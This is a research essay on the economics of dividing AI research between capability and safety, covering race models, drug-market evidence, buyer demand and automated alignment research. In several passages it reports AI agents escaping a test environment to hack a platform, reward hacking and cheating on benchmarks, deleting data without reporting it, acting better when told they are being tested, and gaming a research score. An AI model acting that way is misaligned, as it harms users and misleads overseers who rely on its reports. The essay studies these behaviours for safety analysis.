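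However, a productivity gain can shift the split only by a limited amount. With λ at 0.5, doubling a can at most quadruple r, if payers treat the two directions as perfect substitutes, or cut it to a quarter, if they insist on fixed proportions. Moving the ratio from 2:1 to 20:1 through productivity alone would require a to rise more than threefold, even with perfect substitutes.

The numbers change somewhat with λ. If λ is 0.8, so that extra resources add nearly proportional progress, doubling a multiplies r by 1.78 when ε is 2 and by 0.68 when ε is 0.5. If λ is 0.2, it multiplies r by 1.47 when ε is 2 and by 0.56 when ε is 0.5. In both cases, whether ε is above or below 1 still determines which way resources move.

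λ matters more if it differs between the two directions. In Gan's model of compute allocation, half of safety learning at the starting allocation needs no compute of its own, for example because the company learns by studying models already in use. Doubling safety's share of compute therefore speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. At that starting point, 1% more compute adds about 0.5% to the pace of capability research but only 0.25% to the pace of safety learning. A profit-seeking company would then set the ratio of capability to safety resources at twice the ratio of the value of progress in the two directions. Safety progress could be worth a great deal to payers and still attract little compute if much of it happens without dedicated compute.

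### Assumptions most likely to fail

**Competition between a few companies.** Frontier AI research lacks free entry, but this may not be a serious problem in itself, because Acemoglu's 2007 paper obtains the same kind of results when a monopolist or a few large firms supply the technology. However, the firms in that paper only sell technology, whereas AI companies may also be competing for a lead that only one of them can have.

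*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in such a race. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company destroys the future profits of all three. In the model, the companies finish in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months if they all followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff.

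At the racing pace, a month's delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the period) by 0.083. Without the prize, the companies would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, so they would slow down. Gan attributes the difference to the contest. Gan chose the contest's strength to make the companies put half their compute into capability research, so the comparison shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such a pace, but doesn't measure how strong the real contest is.

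In the two-direction model, a contest of this kind raises κ, because capability progress improves a company's chance of winning as well as attracting more customers. New entrants could raise κ further. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety toward speed. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off. Companies' spending on capability research may therefore be a poor guide to what the results are worth, even to the companies themselves.

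Rival firms sometimes pause instead of racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, while the safe level of capability rises over time. If the firms are equally advanced and only slightly above the safe level, both pause. If they are far above it, both race. This is a problem for the two-direction model, in which the relative value of capability progress falls steadily as capability gets further ahead of safety. If firms behave as they do in the paper, a wide gap could push resources toward capability, just when the two-direction model predicts the strongest pull toward safety.

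**Value that depends on expectations.** The model treats payers as customers who pay for the progress they receive. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies finance their budgets largely from outside investment, which depends on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. A hospital may refuse to buy a model that makes dangerous mistakes, but the lost sale has little effect on the research budget if investors believe that someone will fix the mistakes within two years. Capability and safety could then be complements for customers but still look like substitutes to the company. Expectations can also change suddenly, for example after a serious accident, and κ would change with them.

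In the two-direction model, progress in one period does not affect productivity in the next. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard research function from growth economics in which progress also depends on the technology's current level. The strength of that effect in each direction determines whether an early lead in capability grows or shrinks.

The model also measures all research resources in one unit, although safety research may need relatively more people and capability research relatively more chips. Acemoglu makes a similar simplification in the 2007 paper by measuring the cost of all technology in units of final output. He says the main results would hold without it as long as different technologies needed inputs in the same proportions. If chips become cheap and good researchers stay scarce, the two directions of AI research will not benefit equally.

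**Payers who bear only part of the harm.** A company that releases a dangerous model does not pay for all the damage. In Gan's model of the race, each of the three companies considers only a third of the danger its speed creates. If a company likewise receives only a third of what its safety research is worth to the industry, κ is three times what it would be if one owner held all three companies. With λ at 0.5, that makes r 4.3 times as large if ε is 2, three times as large if ε is 1, and 2.1 times as large if ε is 0.5. Even the owner of all three would ignore harm to everyone else, and Gan's common rule also leaves out that harm because it includes only the companies' own stakes.

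The effects of the contest and of ignored harm multiply. If the prospect of winning doubles what capability progress is worth to a company, and the company receives a third of the value of its safety progress, κ rises sixfold. Gan finds a similar interaction when removing the two causes from the race one at a time. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. Removing it second has much less effect, because companies already bear the full danger they create. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%.

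## Estimating what each direction is worth to those who pay

In the two-direction model, doubling κ, the relative demand for capability, doubles the research split r if ε is 1. Real research may follow demand less closely. Economists have studied this best in medicine, where regulators record every new drug and sales figures show how much people spend on each disease.

### How closely invention follows demand

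A large market may attract research, but a good drug also creates a large market, so comparing sales with discoveries cannot separate the two effects. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) avoided this problem by using the aging of the American baby boomers, which shrank the market for drugs that young people take and enlarged the market for those that middle-aged people take, regardless of what chemists were discovering. They estimated how much people of each age used each category of drug and calculated how changes in population and income alone would alter each market. They then compared the results with the new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved.

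A drug category's potential market is what its sales would be if people of each age went on buying as before. A 1% increase in that market led to about 4% more new nongeneric drugs, and 4% to 6% more drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States. Actual sales also grew by about 4% for every 1% of potential growth, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual sales.

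Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response. They used sales in fourteen countries and isolated the changes in demand that came from national income and deaths from each disease. A market that was 10% larger attracted only about 2.3% more new drugs, or one new drug for every $2.5 billion of additional revenue. They suggest that easy discoveries run out as a market grows, or that added competition lowers profit margins. They also call Acemoglu and Linn's estimate of 4% much higher than others in the literature, but that estimate refers to the potential market. For actual sales, the two studies differ by a factor of about four.

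Governments can create demand too. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines. Acemoglu and Linn describe these policies as a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, a 1993 decision that Medicare would pay for flu shots, and a 1986 scheme that insured the makers of certain vaccines against lawsuits. Clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold. Finkelstein judged the extra innovation socially wasteful for several of the diseases, though small.

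An earlier version of the study, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, estimates that an extra dollar of annual revenue led to 5 to 6 cents of extra investment in a vaccine. This money went into clinical trials, which bring existing technology to market. Finkelstein detected no increase in pre-clinical trials or patents, where fundamentally new technology would start.

In the two-direction model, with ε at 1 and λ at 0.5, a 10% rise in κ raises capability progress relative to safety progress by about 5%, which falls between the two drug estimates. The vaccine result suggests that if hospitals start paying more for reliable agents, AI companies will probably first test their models more and apply methods they already have. They may not develop new ideas for controlling a model more capable than its developers. The timing will certainly differ, because drug research responds to expected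 demand 10 to 20 years in advance, while an AI company can move its chips within days.

### Who pays for what

Customers pay more for a more capable model because it can do more of their work. They pay for safety if they expect to be harmed without it. Investors fund research long before it earns anything, largely for a chance to own part of the company that leads the market. They would lose their stake if an accident ruined the company, so they have some reason to want safety, but no reason to count losses beyond that stake.

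Courts and insurers can turn harm to other people into a cost for the company. If an agent deletes a supplier's records, a court may order the company that deployed it to pay, and an insurer that expects such claims can charge less for an agent that is less likely to cause them. Liability works poorly for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company and its insurer own. The threat of lawsuits can also deter companies from making a product, so insuring vaccine makers against lawsuits could encourage vaccine research.

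Regulators create demand for research that helps companies comply. In September 2026 six large AI and chip companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and accepted its four layers of safety controls and audits. Passing an audit takes safety work, so the accord should lower κ somewhat. But it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan argues that each company gains as much as before from speeding up.

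Governments and philanthropists can pay for research that no customer would buy. Public money funds a large share of medical research. In 2004, according to Dubois and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health spent $28.5 billion on research, while the members of the drug industry's main association spent about $40 billion. To have a similar effect on automated AI research, public money would have to pay for compute as well as researchers.

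### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone

An agent that does not cheat on its task or delete files is safer for its user. But a method that keeps a very capable model from escaping its developers' control protects everyone, including people who never use AI. Each customer would get this protection even if someone else paid for it, so each has a reason not to pay.

Suppose such a method costs $1 billion to develop and is worth $10 billion to the world, but the developer's own customers get only $500 million of that. The developer cannot recover the cost from its customers, even if it charges them the full value of their protection. Acemoglu and Linn mention a similar problem in medicine, where the economist Michael Kremer has argued that there is too little research on malaria because the people who suffer from it cannot pay much. By contrast, many of the people whom AI puts at risk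 could afford protection, but no seller can offer it to them one at a time.

The two kinds of safety overlap. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes this as reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the task properly. It also reports a finding by Anthropic researchers that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that is generally true, customers who insist on honest agents also pay for some protection for everyone else.

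Buyers may pay less for safety than it is worth, even when they benefit from it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing companies that build products on it. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take sales from rivals, so competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

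The model's provider first invests in safety and then bargains with each agency over the fee. If safety training costs $7 million and saves the agencies $10 million, and bargaining gives the provider half of the savings, the provider receives $5 million and loses $2 million on the training. Tsoy finds that the provider may underinvest in safety for this kind of reason. This matters for the research split because providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic divide compute between capability and safety research. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and including them would widen the gap between what safety is worth and what the provider earns from it.

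### Evidence that buyers want safety

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks, including one for how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. In one, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

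OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. According to InternetUA, the rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The worst agent cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Frontier models' safeguards against misuse vary as widely, by a factor of a hundred according to the headline of *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

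Differences this large give buyers a reason to choose one agent over another, and companies that make their agents honest presumably expect a return. Until now, buyers have had little independent evidence to compare, because most public safety data came from developers' own tests. Customers may pay more for honest agents if independent scores show which ones are honest. Demand should also grow as agents take on longer jobs without supervision. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model that pursues goals by unauthorized means may cause harm once deployed, particularly where the stakes are high.

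But the tracker measures what companies sell, which is only weak evidence of what buyers will pay. Google sells both Neon and Flash, so either many buyers accept a high cheating rate in exchange for something else, or they did not know about it. Sales figures alone would not show how much buyers value honesty, because a company with honest agents may also have more capable ones. A better test would compare orders before and after the scores came out, among models of similar capability and price.

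Published scores can also attract research that makes models look honest. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) added a line to one test saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and used a single environment built to tempt the model, and peralice calls the results very tentative. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, although the two have the same rate in Gray Swan's tests. Buyers who rely on one score may therefore get less honesty than they think they are paying for.

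### Evidence that companies have little reason to supply it

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classifies 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It also assesses whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, and interpretability for 24%. Human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to offend people and more likely to answer helpfully, so a company has good commercial reasons to work on it.

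Delaney and colleagues identified three areas with few or no papers where they did not expect incentives to improve much: deliberately building small examples of misaligned models to study, risks from interactions between many AI systems, and designing systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs. They did not include techniques for limiting the harm that a misaligned model can do, although that area also had no papers.

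Anthropic's live monitoring of its own agents, which came two years later, is a technique of this kind. A company that runs many agents needs such monitoring to protect itself, so the incentive to develop it arose once companies ran many agents. Anthropic's research on models that learned to cheat is close to the first of the three neglected areas, so companies do some work there too. The 2024 study counts papers and omits unpublished research, so it cannot show the share of compute. It is more useful as a guide to which safety research customers' money will fund.

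The race between companies could matter more than customers' preferences. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a company that cuts safety spending improves its position in a race and gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. The companies could keep cutting until winning was barely worth it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by the political economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is very valuable. Safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays arrival. As more firms enter, they shift resources toward speed, which raises the risk for all of them because a catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

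That is also why, above a critical market size, firms race to build an AGI even when its expected value is negative. As Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that stays out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. With few competitors, giving each firm more resources can improve safety because a firm can then work on both directions, but this effect changes at the same critical size. We therefore can't tell which direction will gain just from the growth in an AI company's compute.

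These results depend on the prize for being first. *Against racing to AGI* uses a table of payoffs to present the usual case for racing, mainly between countries. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so racing is better for each side whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the table overstates the benefits of racing, because the winner may not be able to dominate the losers, and understates the danger to the winner. If investors came to agree, κ would fall without any change in what customers want. For now, the large sums companies raise suggest that investors still believe in the prize.

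### Misdirected research without outside harm

Markets can misdirect research even if nobody outside the market gets hurt and buyers pay inventors the full value of every discovery. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show in *On the Direction of Innovation* that competing researchers crowd into the most valuable problems. A researcher who joins a popular problem considers the chance of solving it first, but not the loss to others who would have solved it anyway.

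Suppose two teams can each work on one of two problems. Solving the first is worth $100 million and solving the second $60 million, and each team has a 50% chance of solving the problem it chooses. If both choose the first, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, so their expected total is $75 million, or $37.5 million each. A team that switched to the second problem would expect only $30 million, so both stay. If they split up, however, their expected total would be $80 million, which is $5 million more. If the first problem is a capability problem and the second a safety problem, both teams work on capability, even though the total would be higher with one team on each.

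A single company that owned both teams would assign them to different problems. A company with a million AI researchers can avoid this waste among its own copies, but it has no reason to avoid crowding out its rivals' researchers. The distortion favors whichever problem is most valuable, so it would favor safety research if that problem were a safety problem.

*The Direction of Innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) adds that firms race toward easy projects, and that inventors don't receive all the value of later work that builds on theirs. Suppose one line of research gives a small improvement next month and another gives the whole industry a better foundation in two years. A company that fears losing the small improvement to a rival may pursue it first, even if it would prefer the second line if it had no rivals. AI systems make this worse if they speed up easily checked work the most. The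 paper also shows that rewarding inventions according to their value doesn't generally correct the direction of research, because the right reward depends on the projects that firms gave up. Paying the full value of safety progress would therefore reduce the bias toward capability, but might not remove it.

### Setting a range for κ

Because nobody has measured κ directly, the easiest starting point is what companies already do. If a company has chosen its research split to earn the most, we can work backward from r. Before further automation, a is 1, and the model's formula gives

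κ = r^(1−λ+λ/ε)

The table gives illustrative values of κ that would explain splits of 16 to 1 and 8 to 1 when λ is 0.5. Anthropic's split was 16 to 1 in one week of July, and a more generous count of safety work might make it 8 to 1. The last column shows the κ for 16 to 1 as if a single owner held all three companies. It divides κ by 6, the combined effect of the contest and ignored harm in the earlier example.

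| ε | κ if r is 16 | κ if r is 8 | r under a single owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 23 | 4.8 |

A forecaster has to choose κ and ε together. A κ of 64 with an ε of 2 would imply a split of 256 to 1, which nobody has observed, while a κ of 8 with an ε of 0.5 would imply 4 to 1.

The next step is to check κ by asking those who pay. Their answers can be used to estimate how much of each group's money depends on the next improvement in capability and how much on the next improvement in safety. Customers could rank pairs of models that differ in price, ability and cheating rate. Investors could say how they would value a company that was six months behind its rivals, or one that had just had a serious accident. If the κ estimated this way is far from the one in the table, the company may not be maximizing profit, or its split may have been unusual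 that week.

Society's κ must also account for everyone outside the industry. Capability research benefits them too, since users often gain more from a better model than they pay for it. Suppose companies receive a quarter of the value of capability progress and a twelfth of the value of safety progress. Society's κ is then a third of the companies' κ, rather than the twelfth it would be if companies received all the value of capability progress. The strength of the contest is even less certain. In Gan's illustrative race, the prize makes a company accept about eleven times as much added risk to finish a month sooner. If the contest raised κ in the same proportion, and companies also received only a third of safety's value, the single owner would put about two-thirds of its research into safety at an ε of 1.

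### Judging whether ε is above or below 1

Spending on safety can rise even if capability and safety are not complements. In Tsoy's model, the costs of production and of safety accidents add up, so a dollar saved on one is worth as much as a dollar saved on the other. A more capable AI model leads firms to produce more, which raises the value of both savings by the same proportion and so leaves the value of safety relative to capability unchanged.

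The better test is safety's share of what payers spend. Multiplying relative value by relative progress gives

spending on capability / spending on safety = κ · (Y_c / Y_s)^(1−1/ε)

When capability grows faster than safety, this ratio falls if ε is below 1 and rises if ε is above 1. For example, a bank might spend $10 million a year on more capable AI and $1 million on making it safer. Then a new model doubles what the AI can do but is no safer. If the bank's spending rises to $14 million and $2 million, safety's share has grown from 9% to 12.5%, which suggests that capability and safety are complements. If it rises to $20 million and $1.5 million, safety's share has fallen to 7%, which suggests that they are substitutes. The comparison works only if κ stayed the same, so a forecaster should avoid periods in which a new law or a well-known accident changed what payers wanted.

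ε also depends on the work customers give to AI. Suppose a job's value is proportional to its number of steps, but one instance of cheating ruins it. If an agent cheats on 4.1% of steps, a job's expected value is highest at about 24 steps, and if it cheats on 0.8%, at about 125. An agent that could handle longer jobs would be worth no more to these customers, and their ε is below 1. For a customer who reads every draft before using it, mistakes are easy to fix, and ε is probably above 1.

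For an AI company, ε depends on who pays for the research. It should be higher while investors pay mainly for a lead over rivals, and lower once most revenue comes from agents that work unattended. A range from 0.5 to 2 seems reasonable for now. For society, values below 1 are more plausible, because the ability to build a system is worth very little without the means to control it. That ability could even have negative value, as AGI does in the race model when the market is larger than the critical size. The formula for relative value cannot produce a negative number, so in that case it would overstate the value of capability research to society even with an ε well below 1.

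## Estimating how much AI speeds up each direction

If AI agents triple the output of a company's capability teams and double the output of its safety teams, the relative productivity gain, a, is 1.5. No company has published both figures, but a forecaster can narrow the range by estimating how much AI helps with the tasks in each kind of research. That depends largely on how easy the results are to verify.

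### Why verifiability matters twice

Verifiability affects how good AI systems become at a task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This works well for writing computer programs, which are easy to test automatically, but badly for choosing a new research direction, which has no agreed score and may take years to prove right or wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

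Verifiability also limits how much of an AI system's output a company can use. Suppose 30% of the improvements that agents propose work, and the company's check accepts all of those. If the check also accepts 1% of the failures, about 98% of the accepted proposals work. If it accepts 40% of the failures, only about 52% do. Running ten times as many agents doesn't improve these percentages, because the good and bad proposals increase in the same proportion.

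Checking results also takes time. If a reviewer needs four hours for each result, ten reviewers can check about 100 a week, whether the agents produce 200 or 20,000. A test that runs on a computer doesn't have this limit as long as there are enough chips.

### How measurement steered research before AI

Cancer research shows this effect well because some treatments take much longer to test than others. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials. The trial for patients whose cancer had spread followed them for about a year, and the trial for patients with early cancer followed them for about nine. Patents usually start before trials do, so a company that needs nine years to prove its drug works has less time to sell it without competition.

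Budish and colleagues found that companies ran far fewer trials for the cancers that patients survive longest. Long survival did not deter research in the same way for blood cancers, where regulators often accept a quick measure, such as a change in blood cells, in place of survival. The researchers estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

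AI companies depend much less on patents, but the fear of losing their lead gives them a similar preference for quick results.

Quick measures can also attract people to the wrong project. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which groups of people searched for the most valuable of several projects. When the experimenters revealed the value of a project that was good but not the best, people settled for it. The groups became much less likely to find the best project, and some would have done better with no data.

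A safety benchmark can draw research toward what it measures. If it shows that a certain training method makes a model somewhat more honest, a company may assign thousands of agents to refine that method and none to a better approach that no benchmark measures.

### Wehner's forecast for ten research areas

In early 2026 the researcher Wehner forecast the order in which AI would speed up different areas of AI research tenfold. The forecast covers five areas of safety research and five of capability research. Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, weighted the factors by importance and added up the results. A higher total means AI should speed up the area sooner.

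The factors include the quality of feedback, the amount of training data, the length of typical tasks, and how much the work relies on engineering rather than new insights. Wehner also considered how much a shortage of compute holds the area back, how much money companies can make from progress, and how much damage scheming could do. Scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, is a greater problem for safety research because a scheming model has a reason to sabotage the methods that would expose it.

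Capability research did better on five of the seven factors. Safety research did better on compute because it usually needs less, and neither had an advantage on task length. Agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks) and training efficiency ranked highest because both have clear measures of progress and large expected profits.

The exception among the capability areas is research on better algorithms for pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Testing these algorithms takes so much compute that extra AI labor adds little. Among the safety areas, Wehner expects the largest early gains in tests for dangerous capabilities and in AI control, which tries to limit the harm that a misaligned model can do. Alignment theory ranks last because it relies on insight and progress is hard to judge.

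Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. The ranking is sensitive to the weights, and both the weights and the scores are guesses. Better models might also speed up all ten areas at almost the same time, and then the order would hardly matter. The forecast leaves out how easily researchers can divide the work among many agents, where people remain a bottleneck, the effects of partial automation, and how researchers would move between areas. It also assumes that AI will keep advancing through current methods. If progress required a new idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, capability research would depend more on insight too.

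The forecast would be more useful for estimating a if its score left out profit. Profit determines how much labor companies assign to a direction, not how productive that labor is, and the two-direction model already counts it in κ, the relative demand for capability. Removing profit from the score would probably narrow the gap between the directions.

The forecast also gives an order of arrival, whereas *a* is a ratio that changes over time. Suppose that by 2030 automation has multiplied the output of capability research by 10 but the output of safety research by only 2.5, so *a* is 4. If safety research also reaches a multiple of 10 in 2032 and capability research hasn't sped up further, *a* is back to 1.

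### Agents that work on alignment

In 2026, two studies from Anthropic and its fellowship program tested how well AI agents do safety research when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's help. People may face the same problem when they supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

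In the experiment, a small model labeled training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learned from those labels. A method's score is the share it recovers of the gap between the small model's performance and what the larger model would reach with correct labels. If those are 60% and 80% accuracy, a method that gets the larger model to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The agents ran their own experiments and shared findings and code. They did better when each started from a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

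The result is impressive but hard to convert into an estimate of speedup. The people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring any number of times. When Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to new data, one worked on both mathematics and code, the other only on mathematics. They also tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

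Even this task was less verifiable than it looked. Some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see which worked, so they didn't need the weak model's help. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) covered more kinds of safety work. They chose ten ways models misbehave and, for each one, found a small open model that showed it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the results on three to five tests whose questions the agents never saw.

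The score was again the share of a gap that a method closed, this time between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another scores 30%, while an ordinary average would give 50%. The table gives the best result for each failure, the main benchmarks behind the score, and the benchmark the researchers hid from the agents.

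| Failure | Benchmarks the agents worked on | Hidden benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's false belief | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty: answering confidently without knowing | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, AbstentionBench, a calibration test | SciQ | 39% |
| Hallucination: making claims that a given source does not support | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | 40% |
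| Power seeking: acquiring advantages covertly or harmfully | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 41% |
| Privacy violation: revealing personal information | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | European privacy law in PrivaCI-Bench | 57% |
| Social bias: letting a person's group shape the text | Reference letters, professional biographies, racial stereotypes | Scenes with new occupations | 60% |
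| Jailbreaks: obeying a harmful request in disguise | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 67% |
| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in data | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | 79% |
| Deception: stating what the model knows to be false | MASK | DeceptionBench | 82% |
| Reward hacking: exploiting the score instead of doing the task | Choices between reward and the user's aim, tampering with a grading rubric | Reward against ethics in MACHIAVELLI | 96% |

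On the hidden benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations with an AI auditor that made up its own scenarios, the trained models behaved better on almost every failure. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalize, so someone has to build several good benchmarks first.

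Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in AI safety (two and a half years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. According to Anthropic, it performed 20% better on deception.

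The agents had an important advantage because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the human researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is more useful for estimating a. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. If the 6.4 hours are clock time for all five agents, the search cost about $130 in model use, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's idea. The training chips would add to the agents' cost.

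The methods that improved safety may also have made the models less useful. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced capability, but their samples were so small that a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points could go unnoticed. A company would pay less for a method that makes a model honest but less useful.

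In a separate test on a much more capable model, the agents came close to Anthropic's own results. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Both scores cover only the ten failures, so they don't show that the agents could replace the rest of that training.

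Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies use to make models more capable. They measured capability only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The study also leaves out failures that nobody has a benchmark for, including any that will first appear in more capable models. Cheating was rare, at 39 of 1,601 methods, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. It mostly consisted of rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

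### Safety work without a score

Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because a benchmark measures whether a method works. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous when human judgment is the only check, because people may miss the researchers' errors. For example, an agent might write a convincing but wrong argument that a new model can't deceive its developers. If the reviewers accept it, the company may release a model that it would otherwise have held back. Automating this kind of safety research could therefore make it worse.

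The alignment researcher Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, places the bottleneck before any experiment starts. Africa divides research into four categories:

1. Carrying out a specified task, such as running a known test on a new model.
2. Open-ended technical work in one field, such as adapting a method to a new setting.
3. Formalization, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question.
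4. Strategic judgment about which questions matter.

In March 2026, Africa expected AI to automate nearly all of the first category within 6 to 12 months. For formalization, Africa expected a gain of about a factor of two, mainly because AI can suggest many versions of a question for people to judge, and no larger change within 18 months. Deceptive alignment, for example, is when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. An agent can write twenty definitions of it in a minute, but a researcher who wants to test for it still has to choose one that is clear enough to know that the test measures the right thing.

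Africa admits that there is little quantitative evidence on formalization. METR has since added some in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes research tasks that require judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, as Newsroom America reports. Meanwhile, the length of the well-defined tasks that models could complete had been doubling about every four months.

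Wen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own agents' success. They expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting flaws. The two sides therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest, since automated researchers are already good at improving a safety score but people still have to decide which scores are worth improving.

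*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment research in a way that fits the two-direction model well. Empirical alignment research runs experiments toward a goal that someone has already defined. It needs almost the same skills as capability research, so automation should speed up both by similar amounts. Conceptual research works out what the goal should be and how to measure it, which for Cotton-Barratt includes designing benchmarks. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it lacks a reliable signal of progress.

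Direct alignment work makes a particular model safer, for instance by having AI systems check its training data for examples that reward cheating. This work is closer to engineering than to science, and a company could do much more of it if AI labor were cheap. But it builds on the other two, because checking training data requires knowing what to look for.

### How fast capability research has become

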